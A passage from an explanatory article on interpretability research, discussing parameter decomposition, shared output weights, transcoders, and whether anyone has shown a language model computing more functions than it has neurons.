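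The developer nevertheless defended the undivided output matrix. A network adds a great deal of noise if it reads each circuit's result from the shared neurons separately and writes it back to the residual stream. It usually does better to apply one linear map to everything. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, for example, the output weights are close to a single pseudoinverse. A decomposition therefore doesn't need one component for every feature that passes through a layer. If a layer rotates all its features together, the developer would want to count that as one operation.

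The assumption that the components add up may also be wrong. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features that share one dimension, with h = f1 − f2. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature's circuit contributed its own weight of 2, the sum would be 4. We could treat the shared weight as one component, but they argue that this is less natural when features share a weight only in part.

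Another approach is to train transformers in which almost all weights are zero. Their circuits are much easier to read, but we can't learn directly from them how circuits are arranged in ordinary dense models.

### Have researchers counted more functions than neurons?

None of these studies shows a language model computing more functions than it has neurons. To show this, researchers would need to identify more distinct functions than there are neurons, with evidence that the neurons compute each function and that the model uses the results.

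The number of features in the one-layer transformer's transcoder doesn't show that the model computes more functions than it has neurons. The transcoder has 4,096 features, and a model with only 2.9 million parameters is too small to have that many neurons alongside its embeddings, but the researchers chose the number of features. Each feature also has its own ReLU, so the transcoder can use many features to approximate a single complicated function, much as many short straight lines can approximate a curve.

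Parameter decomposition could provide a better count, because it can find more components than there are neurons, and it tests whether the network needs each component. In early results, components rarely outnumbered neurons in models such as GPT-2 small. But one of the method's developers has mentioned a weight matrix in a tiny language model that split into far more active components than it had rows or columns, and warned that this result was very preliminary.

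Compound words would be a good test. A model may recognize more word pairs than a layer has neurons, and detecting each pair requires an AND. The same developer expects a decomposition of the input weights to contain one component per pair, active only for that pair. If researchers found more such components than neurons in a real layer, and removing each one impaired the model only on the corresponding pair, they could count the components to find how many of these ANDs the layer computes.
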